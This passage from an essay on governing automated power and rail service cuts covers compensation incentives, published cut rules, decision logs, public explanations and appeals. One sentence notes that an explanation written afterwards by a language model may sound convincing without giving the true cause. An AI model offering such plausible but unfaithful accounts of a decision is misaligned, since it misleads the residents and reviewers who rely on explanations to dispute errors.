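Because of the payment, the controller avoids the 48-hour cut and instead cuts off two districts for exactly a day each. If the company instead owed £2 for every hour after the fourth, the totals would be £328,000 for the 48-hour cut, £320,000 for the two day-long cuts and £300,000 for rotating cuts, so the controller would rotate. The company would then owe no compensation, so better-designed compensation need not cost more.

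Charges for cutting service affect decisions only when the decision-maker pays them. If the infrastructure manager's software recommends a cancellation and the train company pays the refunds, the refunds give the manager no reason to make the software avoid cancellations. On the grid, the local network company pays for long rotating cuts. It chooses which feeders to cut, so the charge gives it a reason to share the cuts out, though charging the company seems unfair because it did not cause the shortage.

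### Notice, reasons and appeal in seconds

Nobody can hold a hearing before a relay trips, so people get notice only if the rule is published in advance, in a form that lets them work out what it means for them. British households can look up the letter of their block for rotating power cuts and find it in the timetable. A railway could publish a rule that it cancels a late train only if another with free seats follows within 30 minutes, which passengers could check against the departure board.

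A company can tell each household its own block and its place in the order of cuts, and publish how much demand each category of exemption protects, without showing which line feeds the waterworks. Operators object that a published list of protected feeders would help saboteurs. That is a fair objection to publishing addresses, and some utilities in Texas declined to say which neighbourhoods they had cut. A regulator can inspect the full list in confidence.

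The record of a decision should include the information the controller had at the time, the plan it chose, the best alternative, and any limit that ruled the alternative out. It should also name anyone who overrode the decision and give the software version, so that somebody can run the decision again. The AI Act requires those who use high-risk systems to keep the automatic logs for at least six months. A utility should keep these logs for years, because a pattern of repeated cuts may take several winters to appear.

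The explanation given to the public can be much shorter than the record. If a controller adds past outages to each feeder's score, the explanation could read: "Your line went off at 18:10 because it had the lowest score, 110. The next lowest was 112. Your line had been off for 4 hours this winter and that one for 8." A resident who knows the line had been off for 12 hours could see that the record is wrong and dispute it, which they could not do if told only that "the system selected your area."

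Software that learned from practice may not produce reasons for cutting off particular users, and an explanation written afterwards by a language model may sound convincing without giving the true cause. If the software is restricted to plans that satisfy a published rule, the operator can at least explain a cut by pointing to the rule.

Reviews after a cut have to deal with two kinds of complaint. Some people will say that the operator broke its rule, for example by leaving a feeder off past its limit. Others will accept that it followed the rule but call the rule unfair, as residents of a district that is always cut first might. A customer service desk can handle the first kind, but only the body that set the weights can answer the second. As in hospital appeals, the reviewers should not include the people who made the decision.

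A successful complaint should also affect who is cut off in the next event. If an error left a feeder without power for six hours, the utility can count those hours double in its record, which moves the feeder further down the order for disconnection. Residents then get back some of the service they lost.
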